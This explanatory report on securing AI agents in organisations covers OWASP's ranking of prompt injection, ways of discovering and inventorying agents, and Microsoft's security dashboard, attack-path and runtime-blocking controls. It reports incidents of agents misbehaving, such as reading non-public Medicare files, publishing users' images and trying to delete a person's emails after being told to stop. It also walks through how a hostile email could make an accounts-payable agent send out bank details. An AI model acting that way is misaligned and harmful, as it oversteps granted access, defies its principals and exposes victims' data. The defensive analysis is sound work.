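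The delay in telling the victim was longer in the Australian Medicare case than in the Hugging Face case. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese confirmed that an OpenAI agent had accessed public and non-public files in a database of Medicare statistics and written files to an internal server. According to AI Central, OpenAI told the Australian authorities on 10 September, three months after it detected the activity. OpenAI has also admitted that agents took 53 images that users had uploaded and put them on websites open to anyone. It cannot tell the people affected because it can no longer match the images to accounts.

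The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) describes thousands of OpenAI agents that posted more than 18,000 messages on a German programming site and disrupted its management. The OECD's monitor uses AI to write summaries like this one, so the details warrant more caution than those in OpenAI's technical report.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, includes an incident closer to everyday office work. An OpenClaw agent used by Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, reportedly tried to delete her emails even though she had told it to stop. The database lists one report of this incident and twelve of the Hugging Face intrusion. Similar accidents have probably happened to people journalists don't follow, and most of those would never be recorded in a database.

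### Why experts rank prompt injection first

In August 2026, OWASP published a new edition of its list for LLM applications, which is separate from its list for agents. OWASP (2026) tested its experts' opinions against incident data. According to ReversingLabs, the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and 6,639 of them had enough detail to classify. The experts' vote counted for three-quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one-quarter.

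The experts voted prompt injection the greatest risk, and it stayed first in the final list, though it would not have made the top ten based on incidents alone. They ranked misinformation, meaning false output that people or other software rely on, near the bottom. It was near the top in the incident data and finished seventh.

OWASP says teams work hard to stop prompt injection, so "fewer clean exploits reach a public database" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*). Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) accepts this explanation and treats the low number of recorded exploits as a measure of defensive spending. The low number could also mean that experts overrate the risk.

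Prevention probably accounts for some of the gap, since filters and training stop many attacks, but it seems unlikely to be the main reason unless companies mostly rely on controls outside the model. If it were, the many poorly defended systems should be having plenty of incidents. More than half of the agents in the AIRQ review fell below its threshold for adequate defences, and many models in Gray Swan's tests were far easier to attack than the best ones. Steve Wilson, who founded the OWASP list, told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them.

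The Common Crawl studies count attempts, and a filter in an email assistant does not remove hostile text from a web page, so strong defences can't directly explain why Khodayari and Acharya found only 13 attempts at data theft. A simpler explanation is that few criminals had tried this route. Google suggests that criminals used to consider such attacks difficult, and that even a compromised AI system often could not carry out a harmful action reliably. It expects this to change as agents become more capable.

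Poor records are another explanation, and probably a stronger one than prevention. Vulnerability databases list flaws, such as EchoLeak, in widely used products. If a fraudster obtained bank details from the accounts-payable agent, the weakness would be in one company's permissions, so probably nobody would create an entry. The company might not notice the theft either, because the agent had permission for every step. By contrast, a chatbot's false answer is visible to whoever reads it, which may partly explain why misinformation appears so often in the incident data.

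Classification could lower the count of injections further. When an injected instruction leads an agent to leak data, a classifier that sorts cases by their result would count the case as disclosure of sensitive information, which ranks second on the list, and not as injection.

None of this proves that the experts are right. OWASP's argument is hard to refute because many incidents could be taken as evidence that the risk is high, and few as evidence that defences are working. Some of the experts also sell those defences. Figures on how many attacks companies block, and on how often similar agents without those defences suffer a theft, would test the argument much better than a count of public records.

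On present evidence, prompt injection is a serious weakness, but there are few public records so far of criminals exploiting it. That justifies ranking it high on a list of risks, but not calling it the most frequent cause of harm. Experts and incident data both point to excessive agency, giving an AI system more functions, permissions or autonomy than its work requires, as a leading risk, and OWASP moved it from sixth place to third. For a finance department, the distinction between serious and frequent risks matters less than it might seem, because removing access that the accounts-payable agent doesn't need limits the harm from both fraudulent emails and the agent's own mistakes.

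### What organisations report about themselves

Surveys can capture incidents that no database records, but only those that organisations have noticed and are willing to admit. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report* for 2026, as summarised by AI Central, found that 92% of organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls for AI. On its own, this figure is weak evidence that missing controls cause breaches. If 90% of organisations without a breach also lacked the controls, the difference would be negligible.

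The same report attributes 43% of AI-related breaches to shadow AI (AI that staff use without approval) and puts their average cost at $5.39 million, compared with $4.99 million for breaches in general. Shadow AI may not be the reason for the higher cost, because companies that allow it may be careless in other ways that make a breach expensive. IBM also sells security products and services.

Some surveys measure how worried people are. *Beware the poisoned prompt*, by Collard, cites a World Economic Forum survey in which 87% of respondents named AI-related vulnerabilities as the fastest-growing cyber risk. Collard works for KnowBe4, which sells security training. The article is about prompt injection, but the respondents were judging AI vulnerabilities of every kind, and they could have given that answer without ever having had an incident.

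## How does an organisation find all the AI it is running?

A company can reduce an agent's permissions only if somebody knows the agent exists. According to Microsoft, the first thing customers ask about governing agents is "Do I even know which agents I have?" Finding them all takes several methods, because people now create agents in many ways and run them in many places.

### Why agents are hard to count

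Staff can build agents without writing code. In Copilot Studio, for example, a clerk can describe a task in ordinary English, connect a mailbox and a folder, and publish the agent the same afternoon. In November 2025, more than 80% of Fortune 500 companies had active agents built with such tools, according to Microsoft's AI security report *Cyber Pulse*. An agent counted as active if it had interacted with a user or run automatically at least once in 28 days, so the figure measures how far the tools have spread but not how many agents each company has. By November 2026, organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, Microsoft's agent management product, which launched in May (Microsoft, 2026).

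Agents on a platform like Copilot Studio appear in that platform's list, but others run on employees' laptops, on rented servers, or inside software that the company bought for another purpose. A video-call program, for example, may include a meeting summariser.

Many agents also work under a person's account. When a coding agent opens a customer file with a developer's login, the log usually shows the developer's name, so an administrator cannot tell from it that an agent was involved.

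Some agents exist for only seconds, so a nightly scan would miss them. SC Media's *Seeing the unseen* quotes Rekha Das of Saviynt, an identity-security company that sells continuous discovery, as saying that thousands of agents can appear every hour. That rate is plausible only for companies whose software launches agents automatically.

Tools differ even in what they count as one agent. Defender, Microsoft's main security product, counts each combination of user, device and agent type as one agent. In an example from Microsoft, the coding agent Claude Code runs in 15 project folders on one person's computer and appears in the inventory once. A tool that counted running copies could just as correctly report 15.

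### What each discovery method finds

Most companies can start with the cloud platforms where people build agents. An inventory program requests each platform's list of agents through the platform's programming interface. In April 2026 Defender's inventory covered Microsoft's own Copilot Studio and Foundry, Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI in this way. Such a list should be nearly complete for agents built with the platform's own tools. But if a developer rents an ordinary server and writes a short program that calls a model in a loop and has access to a mailbox, the platform lists the server but not the agent.

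An organisation can also miss agents because it lacks the right licence. Since 1 July 2026, detecting and listing agents from Copilot Studio and Foundry has required an Agent 365 licence, according to the German article *Microsoft Defender KI-Agent, Cybersicherheit-Automation*.

If every agent logs in under its own identity, the company's directory of accounts also serves as a list of agents. Microsoft's system for this is Entra Agent ID. Microsoft's Joy Chik said in ITPro's *Microsoft opens up Entra Agent ID preview with new AI features* that it became clear soon after the first preview in 2025 that few companies knew how many agents they had. The directory misses agents that use a person's account or a key somebody pasted in, as unofficial agents are especially likely to do. In October 2026 Microsoft said it would extend these identities to unknown agents that its security sensors discover,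 according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray* (2026). The sensors find those agents, and the directory only keeps track of them afterwards.

An agent registry is a central list that combines such sources with agents that people register themselves. Registration works best when unregistered agents cannot run. Microsoft warned customers in *Agent Registry API transition to Agent 365* (2026) that it would close an older registration interface on 15 June and that any agents not re-registered by then would stop working. This gives owners a strong reason to keep the official list accurate, but it does nothing about an agent that an employee installs on a laptop and never registers.

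Network monitoring can find some of those. A gateway between the company's computers and the internet records connections to known AI services, so it could reveal that somebody in sales uses a personal chatbot subscription on a work laptop, but not on a private phone. It would probably miss the meeting summariser as well, because the laptop connects only to the video-call company, whose servers then call the model. A model that runs entirely on the laptop may send no traffic to an AI service. A connection to a chatbot company does not by itself show whether a person or an agent made it.

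Endpoint scans look for agents on an organisation's computers. They matter because, according to Microsoft, a local agent can read files and run code without using managed cloud services. A scan detects the programs on its list and may also find the configuration files that connect them to MCP servers. It misses agents that are not on the list and any agents on computers without the scanning software.

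Developers often leave traces of an agent in code repositories, such as a library for calling language models, a file naming MCP servers or a vendor's access key. A security team can search for these traces to find agents that developers built themselves and host on rented servers, sometimes before anyone has launched them. This search won't find agents that people built without writing code, and it may turn up abandoned experiments that aren't running anywhere.

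The last method is to connect the registry to other vendors' platforms. A sales team might build agents in Salesforce and a data team in Databricks, and each platform has its own console. Microsoft says that once an administrator has connected a supported platform, Agent 365 imports a record of each agent, including its owner and tools. For some platforms it also records what people asked each agent, what the agent did and whether it succeeded. In November 2026 Microsoft was extending Entra identities to agents from 11 outside platforms, including Salesforce, Amazon, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. This method covers only supported platforms, and someone has to know that the sales team uses Salesforce before an administrator can connect it.

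All of these methods may miss AI built into purchased software. To find it, a company has to go through its purchases and ask suppliers which of their products use AI. Expense claims are worth checking too, because an employee who pays for a chatbot may claim the money back from the company.

### Microsoft's count of local agents

In May 2026, Microsoft's endpoint discovery covered only OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own computers, and Microsoft (2026) promised to add others soon. In June, Help Net Security's *Microsoft responds to security challenges facing code, AI agents, and models* reported that Microsoft's registry supported more than 20 types of local agents, a count that included MCP servers.

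Microsoft's documentation confirms the number, listing 23 types for Defender without counting MCP servers. Six run from the command line, five are desktop apps, three are code editors with built-in agents, six are extensions for the VS Code editor, and three are OpenClaw or similar programs.

On 19 October Microsoft announced 35 more types, for a total of 60. Help Net Security and Mynavi News' *Microsoft、AIエージェントの危険な操作を別のAIが監視・制御* (2026) both give these figures. They imply 25 types before the announcement, which fits the earlier list well. Both sources name only a few examples, such as Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot.

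The 60 are difficult to match to named products. A month later, *Manage And Monitor 40 Local AI Agents In Microsoft 365 Admin Centre* (Nair, 2026) described how the same discovery looks to an administrator. Its title gives 40 agents, but its table lists 23. Microsoft's list for Defender also has 23, but the two lists share only 15 names. Together they name 31 types, about half of the 60. The different consoles and dates may explain part of the mismatch. Nair also treats local agents as tools that developers choose deliberately, separate from shadow AI, which might be why OpenClaw is missing from the table.

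A company therefore can't assume that the 60 include the agents its own developers use, or that every Microsoft console shows the same agents. Administrators also can't block every agent they find. In Nair's table, they can block seven of the 23, namely Gemini CLI and the six VS Code extensions. They can detect Claude Code and Cursor but not block them.

The number of agent types a discovery tool supports is a poor measure of its coverage. If nearly all of a company's developers use Claude Code, a tool that detects only Claude Code will find most of the company's local agents, and support for another 59 types will add little. But a tool that supports 60 commercial products may find almost no agents at a company whose developers write their own.

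Defender also looks only at some computers. Microsoft lists these conditions:

- the company has enrolled the device in Defender for Endpoint and holds a Plan 2 licence;
- the device runs a supported version of Windows;
- Microsoft's antivirus is up to date and in active mode, which rules out many companies that use another vendor's antivirus;
- the company uses Microsoft's commercial cloud and not one of its separate government or national clouds.

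The Windows requirement is a serious limitation, since developers are the main users of coding agents and many of them use Macs or Linux. Mynavi News' *Microsoft DefenderがLinuxデスクトップに対応、脅威検知や端末隔離が可能に* (2026) reports that Defender's ordinary protection for Linux desktops reached public preview only in October 2026. The announced features include malware detection and device isolation but not the discovery of AI agents. To get the view that Nair describes, administrators must also enrol each Windows device in Intune, Microsoft's device-management service, and opt in to a preview programme. Information about an agent's network connections requires another licence.

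### What an inventory record should hold

Besides each agent's name, the security team needs to know who is responsible for it, what it is for and what it can reach. The table shows a record for the accounts-payable agent.

| Field | Entry | How the company gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Head of accounts payable, with a deputy as second owner | Somebody enters it |
| Purpose | Answer suppliers' questions about invoices and pass disputes to a clerk | Somebody enters it |
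| Model | Hosted model from an outside vendor, October 2026 version | Agent's settings |
| Tools | Read the shared mailbox, search the document store through an MCP server, send email to any address | Agent's settings |
| Data reached | Purchase orders, contracts and every supplier's bank details | Permissions of its account |
| Identity | A service account that no person or other program uses | Company directory |
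| Last activity | 4 December 2026, reply to a supplier | Activity log |

The record is most useful when someone compares its fields. A reviewer who knew nothing about language models could see in a minute that this agent has more access than its purpose needs.

Software can fill in most of the technical fields. According to Microsoft, Defender shows a cloud agent's model, tools, MCP servers and creation time, and whether it is published. Defender also keeps earlier snapshots of each record, so an investigator can find out when a tool was added. For a local agent, it records the user and device, the dates it first detected the agent and last updated the entry, and whether the agent approves its own actions. HTMD Blog's *Microsoft Intune Adds Local AI Agent Inventory for Better AI Visibility* explains that Intune adds the publisher and how and where the program was installed.

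"Data reached" can mean everything an agent could open, which its permissions show, or only what it has opened, which its logs show. The permissions matter more for judging what an attacker could steal. If an agent has opened far less than its permissions allow, that suggests the company can safely withdraw some of its access. For a local agent, Defender uses the permissions of the person running it, which is realistic because the agent has the same access as that person.

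Information about an agent's owner and purpose usually has to come from people. Microsoft's 2026 Digital Defense Report recommends that every agent's identity include its creator, purpose and human sponsor, according to Mondaq's *Every AI Agent In Your Enterprise Needs A Human*. The article objects that naming someone achieves little unless that person has the means to supervise the agent. Microsoft's *Securing AI Adoption in the DIB-Part 2* (2026), a post for defence contractors, says that every autonomous agent inside Microsoft has several named owners, so that it still has one when its creator changes jobs. An administrator can assign a new owner to an agent that has lost its own, but Microsoft supports this for shared agents only if they were made in Copilot Studio or the simpler Agent Builder.

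### AI bills of materials

An inventory record describes an agent as a whole, while an AI bill of materials lists its components: the model and its version, any known training data, code packages, MCP servers, skills and instructions, with the source of each. It extends the software bill of materials, which lists the packages in a program so that users can check whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for such lists, now have fields for models and datasets.

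Suppose the accounts-payable agent had sent its email through postmark-mcp, the package that secretly copied messages to its developer. When Koi published its warning, the security team could have searched its bills of materials for the package and found the agent within minutes. The version number would have mattered too, because the early versions were harmless. A company with only a list of agents would have known that the agent sends email, but not what software it uses.

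These lists of an AI system's components are often incomplete. A company that rents a model over the internet rarely learns what data the vendor trained it on, and some vendors update a model without changing its name. An MCP server's name stays the same after a rug pull, so the list should also include a hash of each tool's description. A list made when the agent was built also omits any tools users have connected since.

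### Estimating what is missing

A company can use the overlap between two discovery methods to estimate how many agents both missed. Biologists use the same approach, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. For example, they mark and release some fish, then check what share of a later catch is marked.

Suppose a search of cloud interfaces finds 400 agents, a search of network traffic finds 300, and 200 agents appear in both results. The company knows of 400 + 300 − 200 = 500 agents. The first search found 200 of the 300 agents in the second, or two-thirds. If it also found two-thirds of all the agents there are, the total must be 600. In general,

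*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers that each method finds, *m* is the number that both find, and *N* is the estimated total. Here *N* is 400 × 300 / 200 = 600, so about 100 agents are missing from the inventory. Chance alone would make this estimate wrong by about 35 in either direction.

The formula assumes that agents found by the first method are no more likely than others to be found by the second. In practice they usually are, because an official agent on a well-managed platform is easy to find by either method, whereas an agent on a private laptop may be invisible to both. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low, an error that can't be detected from the three counts alone. If the company really had 800 agents and the methods were independent, about 400 × 300 / 800 = 150 agents would appear in both results. If the overlap were instead 200 because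 official agents are easier to find by both methods, the formula would predict 100 undiscovered agents when there were really 300.

The estimate can also be too high. If one method covers only cloud agents and the other covers only agents on laptops, their lists will barely overlap. With an overlap of ten, the formula gives 12,000 agents, which is meaningless because neither method could have found most of what the other did. Poor matching also raises the estimate. If 50 of the 200 shared agents have different names in the two lists and nobody notices, the overlap falls to 150 and the estimate rises to 800.

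A third method helps most if its blind spots differ from those of the first two. For example, the security team could pick 50 employees at random, go through each person's AI tools with them, and check how many are in the inventory. Some employees would hide things, so it would help to promise that nobody will get into trouble. But this check can find chatbots on private phones and agents on home computers, which no scan of company systems will find.

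### What surveys say about visibility

Surveys suggest that few companies believe they have a complete view of the AI they run. A briefing from the AIUC-1 Consortium, which promotes a security standard for AI agents, reports that 21% of executives had complete visibility into agents' permissions, tool use or data access. The consortium prepared the briefing with input from a Stanford research lab and more than 40 security executives. Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* doesn't identify the sample or the sponsor behind the 21% figure, so the figure's precision is hard to judge.

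"Complete" is a demanding standard, so an executive who knew about 95% of the company's agents should answer no. Some of the 21% may also be mistaken, because an executive has no direct way to notice an agent that is missing from the inventory. The question is about what agents can do, so an executive with a full list of the company's agents might still have to answer no.

The same briefing estimates that an average enterprise has 1,200 unofficial AI applications and reports that 86% of organisations cannot see their AI data flows. The estimate must therefore rely on other sources, perhaps the minority of organisations that monitor these flows. It is also a poor measure of risk unless it separates a website that one employee opened once from an agent that reads the company's mail every day.

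Microsoft's *Cyber Pulse* reports that 29% of employees have used unsanctioned AI agents for work. The figure comes from a survey of data security leaders rather than employees. The research firm Hypothesis Group surveyed 1,725 of these leaders online in several countries for Microsoft between 16 July and 11 August 2025. They can report only the unsanctioned use they have noticed or suspect, so the true share could well be higher. It could also be lower if some of them counted ordinary chatbots as agents. Microsoft sells tools for finding such agents. Far more people had agents to use by the end of 2026 than when the survey took place.

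## How does a security dashboard turn signals into a picture of risk?

An inventory record shows that the accounts-payable agent can read every supplier's bank details and email any address. A security leader may have hundreds of such records but time to deal with only a dozen. A security dashboard combines the inventory with findings about accounts, data and settings, so that the most dangerous combinations stand out. Microsoft's Security Dashboard for AI is a useful example because Microsoft also makes the products that supply the findings and documents much of how the parts fit together.

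### Microsoft's dashboard and its releases

The dashboard is a web page that gathers findings from three families of Microsoft products. Entra manages accounts and controls what they can access, Defender looks for threats and weak settings, and Purview tracks sensitive data and who uses it. The dashboard has no sensors of its own, so a company that uses only Defender sees only Defender's findings, along with advice on what else to switch on.

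Microsoft announced the dashboard in *Ambient and autonomous security for the agentic era*. Help Net Security's *Microsoft equips CISOs and AI risk leaders with a new security tool* (2026) covers the public preview. Techzine's *Microsoft secures AI agents with Defender, Entra, and Purview* reports that the dashboard became generally available shortly before a large security conference in San Francisco. Most later changes affected the products that feed the dashboard.

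| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Microsoft announces the dashboard |
| February 2026 | Public preview |
| March 2026 | General availability |
| June 2026 | Microsoft announces previews of a Defender map of agents' connections and Purview reports on agents' access to sensitive data |
| July 2026 | Defender's findings about agents start to require an Agent 365 licence |
| November 2026 | Previews of posture assessment for agents on Amazon, Google and Anthropic platforms, and of a shared risk rating for agents |

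Microsoft's Amanda Lowe (2026) told customers in *Security Dashboard for AI* that the dashboard came with Defender, Entra and Purview at no extra charge. But under the July change, Microsoft requires an Agent 365 licence for discovery, posture findings and threat detection for agents built in Copilot Studio and Foundry. A customer without the licence can presumably still open the dashboard, but Defender no longer supplies those findings for these agents.

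### Three products and one agent

Suppose the accounts-payable agent runs on Foundry, Microsoft's platform for developers, and its mailbox and documents are in Microsoft 365. Each product has information about a different part of the agent.

Entra holds the agent's service account and a record of its logins. Purview can record that the account opened files containing bank details if a person or an automatic classifier has marked those files as sensitive. Defender reads the agent's configuration. Microsoft's Thomas Zou (2025) says in *Start Secure and Stay Secure on your AI Agent Journey* that Defender identifies misconfigurations, excessive permissions and insecure instructions. It is therefore the product most likely to detect that the agent has more access than its job requires.

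Separately, these records look harmless. The login is valid, finance staff open files with bank details every day, and many agents can send email. The risk becomes clear only when somebody connects all three to an agent that reads mail from strangers. Microsoft says in its workshop guidance that without the dashboard, security leaders have to combine the findings by hand, which delays decisions and leaves gaps.

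Software needs a shared identifier to combine these records automatically. Entra might identify the agent by its account, Purview by the account name in a file log, and Defender by a number that Foundry assigned. Since July, Microsoft has used the Agent 365 registry as the single source for its agent inventory, which gives software one list to match the other records against. An agent that works under a clerk's login would still be hard to match, because Purview's finding would name the clerk.

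Microsoft's announcement describes a successful match in which Purview has flagged an agent for oversharing sensitive information. The agent is in quarantine, so users cannot find it and it cannot connect to company resources. The dashboard adds the agent's identity details from Entra and any alerts from Defender. This context affects what the company should do, because oversharing with no other sign of trouble probably comes from a bad setting, but oversharing soon after a prompt injection alert may be theft.

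### What the security leader sees

The dashboard has three main pages. The overview page has a list of recommendations and summary cards for the AI inventory, for misconfigurations and attack paths, and for agents with "sensitive interactions". The inventory page lists agents, models, MCP servers and other AI applications separately. The risk page shows trends and sorts findings into five categories, each with a link to the product where users can investigate.

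Microsoft names the five categories in its documentation but does not define them, so the second column below is a guess at what each would show about the accounts-payable agent.

| Risk category | Likely finding | Probable source |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and access risk | A service account with unusual logins | Entra |
| Data security risk | Bank details in a folder that too many accounts can open | Purview |
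| Cloud security risk | Weak settings in the cloud service that hosts the agent | Defender |
| Misconfigurations and attack paths | An email tool that accepts any address, and a route from the mailbox to the bank details | Defender |
| Agents with sensitive interactions | The agent opened files containing bank details | Purview |

The last category depends on what the agent has done. If the agent has never opened a file with bank details, Purview has no interaction to report, even though a fraudster's email could later cause the agent to open one. Defender can report the excessive permission whether or not the agent has used it.

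On the overview page, the CISO would see the agent only as part of a total. From there, they could open the risk page and follow a link to Defender, where the agent's inventory entry also shows any active alerts. They could also ask Security Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for security staff, plain-English questions such as which agents nobody manages.

By default, only Global Administrators can see all of the dashboard's data. Six other roles can see parts of it, including Security Administrator, Compliance Administrator and AI Administrator. A CISO who only wants to read reports should probably have one of these six roles, because a Global Administrator can change almost anything in a company's Microsoft systems and is a tempting target for attackers. But people with different roles may then see different information on the same page.

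Microsoft describes the view as real-time, but a new customer may have to wait for data. A user commented on Lowe's post that, after two weeks of testing, the overview page's risk area still showed only a message that detection might take 24 hours or more to start. An empty card therefore does not mean that the company has no risky agents.

### Attack paths as a search through a graph

Defender's attack-path analysis looks for chains of weaknesses and permissions that lead from an entry point to something valuable. The usual method is to represent the company's systems as a graph, in which each asset is a point and each arrow shows that access or information can pass from one asset to the next. A small graph for the accounts-payable agent could look like this:

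```
anyone outside -> shared mailbox --+
                                   +-> agent -> service account -> bank details
suppliers -> contracts folder -----+     |

+-> email tool -> any address
```

The agent reads the mailbox and the contracts folder, logs in with the service account, and calls the email tool.

1. The program marks the entry points, which here are "anyone outside" and "suppliers".
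2. It follows every arrow from a marked point and marks whatever it reaches. The first round marks the mailbox and the contracts folder.
3. It repeats this from the newly marked points. The second round marks the agent, the third marks the service account and the email tool, and the fourth marks the bank details and outside addresses.
4. When it marks something the company considers valuable, it follows the arrows back to an entry point. One result is anyone outside → shared mailbox → agent → service account → bank details.

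The program examines each arrow only once, so the search is fast even for a large company. Listing every path is much harder. If an attacker has to pass through five stages with ten possible assets at each, and every asset connects to all ten at the next stage, the graph has 52 points and 420 arrows but 100,000 paths. A list that long would be useless, so a tool has to choose what to show, such as the shortest paths or the arrows that many paths share.

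An arrow shared by several routes is a good one to remove, because doing so blocks them all. If the finance department withdrew the service account's right to read bank details, both routes to them would disappear. Closing the mailbox to strangers would leave one route open, since a supplier could still put hostile text in a contract. The graph can also help the CISO persuade the finance department, because even people who don't understand language models can see from it how a stranger could reach the bank details.

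To steal data through an agent, an attacker needs a path to the data and a path from the agent to the outside, which the email tool provides here. The search therefore has to look for both paths, which together make up Willison's lethal trifecta.

The arrow from the mailbox to the agent is also less certain than the others, because a hostile email works only some of the time, while the service account either has permission to read the bank details or doesn't. A graph with yes-or-no arrows treats a model that follows one hostile email in a thousand the same as one that follows half of them. This is defensible, since a fraudster can send a thousand emails, but the attack path then shows only what is possible, not how likely it is.

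Microsoft's features depend on where a company built its agent. According to Zou, Defender's preview in November 2025 included attack-path analysis for Foundry agents. For Copilot Studio agents, it offered ready-made search queries that an analyst had to run. The map Microsoft announced in June 2026 connects agents with network resources, according to Help Net Security.

### What a risk score can mean

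Lowe describes an "AI risk scorecard" on the overview page, but neither Lowe nor Microsoft's documentation gives a formula for it. Such a score could be a count of open findings, a total that gives severe findings more weight, or the share of recommended controls the company has in place. One of these measures can rise while another falls.

An imaginary company has two critical findings, ten medium ones and 30 low ones, which it weights at 10, 3 and 1 respectively. It has put 18 of 24 recommended controls in place. The table shows how each measure would change if the company took one of three actions.

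| Action | Open findings | Weighted total | Controls in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 80 | 75% |
| Fix 20 low findings | 22 | 60 | 75% |
| Withdraw the agent's access to bank details (one critical finding) | 41 | 70 | 75% |
| Switch on an audit log, which reveals five more medium findings | 47 | 95 | 79% |

Withdrawing the access may well make the company safer than the 20 small repairs would, but it barely changes the count. The weighted total also improves more with the small repairs, although a higher weight for critical findings would reverse that. The audit log makes the first two measures worse because it reveals five problems that already existed.

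Microsoft's overview page seems to combine findings with a measure of controls. For controls, it assesses how far an organisation has implemented Microsoft's own AI security features, so a company that protects its data with another vendor's product might get a poor assessment for something it already does. Microsoft also benefits commercially when customers follow the recommendations.

Some security scores do have public formulas. The 9.3 that Microsoft gave EchoLeak comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which anyone can recalculate. Microsoft also publishes the formula for its classic secure score, an older measure of cloud settings in Defender for Cloud. Each group of recommendations has a maximum number of points, and the customer earns

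points = maximum × *h* / (*h* + *u*)

where *h* is the number of resources that meet the recommendations and *u* the number that do not. If a group is worth ten points and 30 of 40 resources comply, the customer gets 7.5. This is a share of controls in place, weighted by how important Microsoft considers each group.

The newer scores are harder to check. In June, Microsoft (2026) introduced a single risk score for each identity, based on behaviour, access patterns and threat intelligence for all related accounts, sessions and applications. Microsoft lists these inputs but not their weights. If an agent's score doubled overnight, a customer could not tell from this description whether the agent had changed or Microsoft had adjusted the calculation.

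In November, Microsoft previewed "dynamic agent risk", a continuously updated view of each agent's risk. It appears in Defender, Entra, Purview and the Microsoft 365 admin centre, so staff who work in different products should see the same rating. Microsoft does not list the Security Dashboard for AI among the places where the rating appears, although the dashboard takes its data from three of those four products.

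### From a finding to a fix

The overview page lets a security leader delegate a recommendation to a person or group and notify them through Outlook or Teams. But most of the recommendations Microsoft names are to turn on its own features, such as Purview's audit log, insider risk management, or the collection of agents in Entra's registry. A company could carry them all out and leave the accounts-payable agent unchanged. To fix that agent, somebody has to look at the findings about it, usually in Defender or Purview, and then ask the finance department to act.

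Several roles can delegate a recommendation but cannot see its status, so a person who delegates one may have to ask a colleague whether it is finished.

The best fix for the accounts-payable agent is still to revoke its service account's permission to read bank details. This doesn't require a risk score or an alert, but the finance department has to agree that the agent can do its job without that access.

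Conditional Access, a feature of Entra, is more flexible. When an account requests a resource, Entra checks conditions such as the account's current risk level, then grants or refuses access. Microsoft previewed this for agents' identities in November 2025. The identity risk score introduced in June can also trigger a Conditional Access rule automatically. If the accounts-payable agent suddenly searched for forty suppliers' records, its score might rise, and Entra could refuse its next request to the document store.

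The agent may need only seconds to find and email the records, so the rule prevents the theft only if the score rises before the email is sent. If the score rises a minute later, the rule can still stop a second theft.

Refusing all access also stops the agent's legitimate work. *Microsoft Details Controls to Restrict AI Agents During Tasks* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Microsoft described a way to tighten an agent's access in the middle of a task. In Microsoft's example, the agent can keep reading data but can no longer change it. That would stop a hostile email from replacing a supplier's bank details, but the details could still be stolen unless the restriction also covered sending email.

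An agent that runs on an employee's computer often uses the employee's own account, so blocking the account would lock out the employee too. Microsoft said in November that its new controls for local agents can restrict a risky agent while the employee keeps access.

### Blocking an action before it happens

Runtime blocking works inside the agent's loop, between the model's output and the tool. In November 2025 Zou announced real-time blocking of unsafe tool calls for Copilot Studio agents. As of May 2026, Microsoft planned to add runtime blocking and alerts to Agent 365 that June, and in November it extended runtime protection for local agents on Windows.

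Microsoft moved Agent 365's rules to a new settings page, and any existing rule set to "block" stopped blocking on 1 July until the customer defined it again. The old rules had also raised alerts, which Microsoft replaced with entries in a searchable log that customers can use to build their own alerts. A security team that missed the notice could have believed its agents were still protected.

Developers can build such a check into their own agents using Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, an open design. It defines eight points at which the program around the model can consult a policy: when the agent starts and shuts down, when it receives the user's input, before and after each use of the model, before and after each tool call, and before the final output. In the attack on the accounts-payable agent, the important check comes just before the email.

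1. The model produces a call to the email tool, with the supposed auditor's address and the bank details in the body.
2. Before running the tool, the program collects the call and a snapshot of the session, such as the agent's role and its earlier tool calls.
3. Classifiers or other services can add evidence, for example that the text contains bank account numbers.
4. The policy returns a decision to allow the call, allow it with a warning, deny it or escalate it. A rule that permits only addresses on the supplier list would deny this one.
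5. The program enforces the decision.

Microsoft gives the example of a rule that stops an email agent from writing to anyone outside the company. The accounts-payable agent's job is to write to outsiders, so its rule would need a list of suppliers, which somebody would have to keep up to date.

A policy can also depend on what the agent has already read. Microsoft notes, for example, that a credential for the chat service Slack is safe for posting a meeting summary but dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. Ordinary access control cannot make this distinction because it checks only the account and the resource. But the specification stores nothing between checks, so the surrounding program has to include the relevant history in every snapshot. If a snapshot omits the fact that the agent read the confidential document, the rule will not work.

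The Agent Control Standard is a separate project with the same initials, ACS. It launched in May 2026, coordinated by two people from Zenity, which sells security for agents. In September, OWASP announced that the standard had been donated to its GenAI Security Project. The launch announcement had promised that no single company would own or control the standard, and the transfer to a nonprofit community makes that promise more believable.

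The Agent Control Standard has three layers, according to its launch announcement. The first, Instrument, defines hooks, which are points where a platform pauses the agent so that a policy can allow, deny or modify an action. One hook pauses the agent when it stores a memory, which could help against memory poisoning. Microsoft's eight points do not include a separate one for memory, but a check before a tool call would cover an agent that saves its notes through a tool. The second layer, Trace, extends common log formats to describe what agents do. The third, Inspect, extends bills of materials so that they can change as an agent's components change.

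If many platforms adopted the second and third layers, dashboards could combine records from different vendors much more easily. But a platform has the hooks and logs only if its developer builds them, and the project was still looking for platform developers to take part when it launched.

### Agents on Amazon, Google and Anthropic platforms

Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026) describes a preview feature that extends Defender's posture assessment to agents built on Amazon Bedrock, Google Gemini, Google Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude. Once an administrator connects a platform to Agent 365, its agents appear in the same Defender inventory as Microsoft's own, with risk assessments and recommendations.

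The November preview is only partly new, because Microsoft already offered some risk factors and recommendations for Bedrock and Vertex AI agents in April. The July change ended discovery through the older connections in Defender for Cloud. Customers had to move to a feature called registry sync, which Microsoft listed for Bedrock, Vertex AI, Salesforce Agentforce and Databricks Genie. The preview therefore seems to restore, through Agent 365, some of what customers had in spring for Amazon and Vertex AI. It also adds Gemini and Claude.

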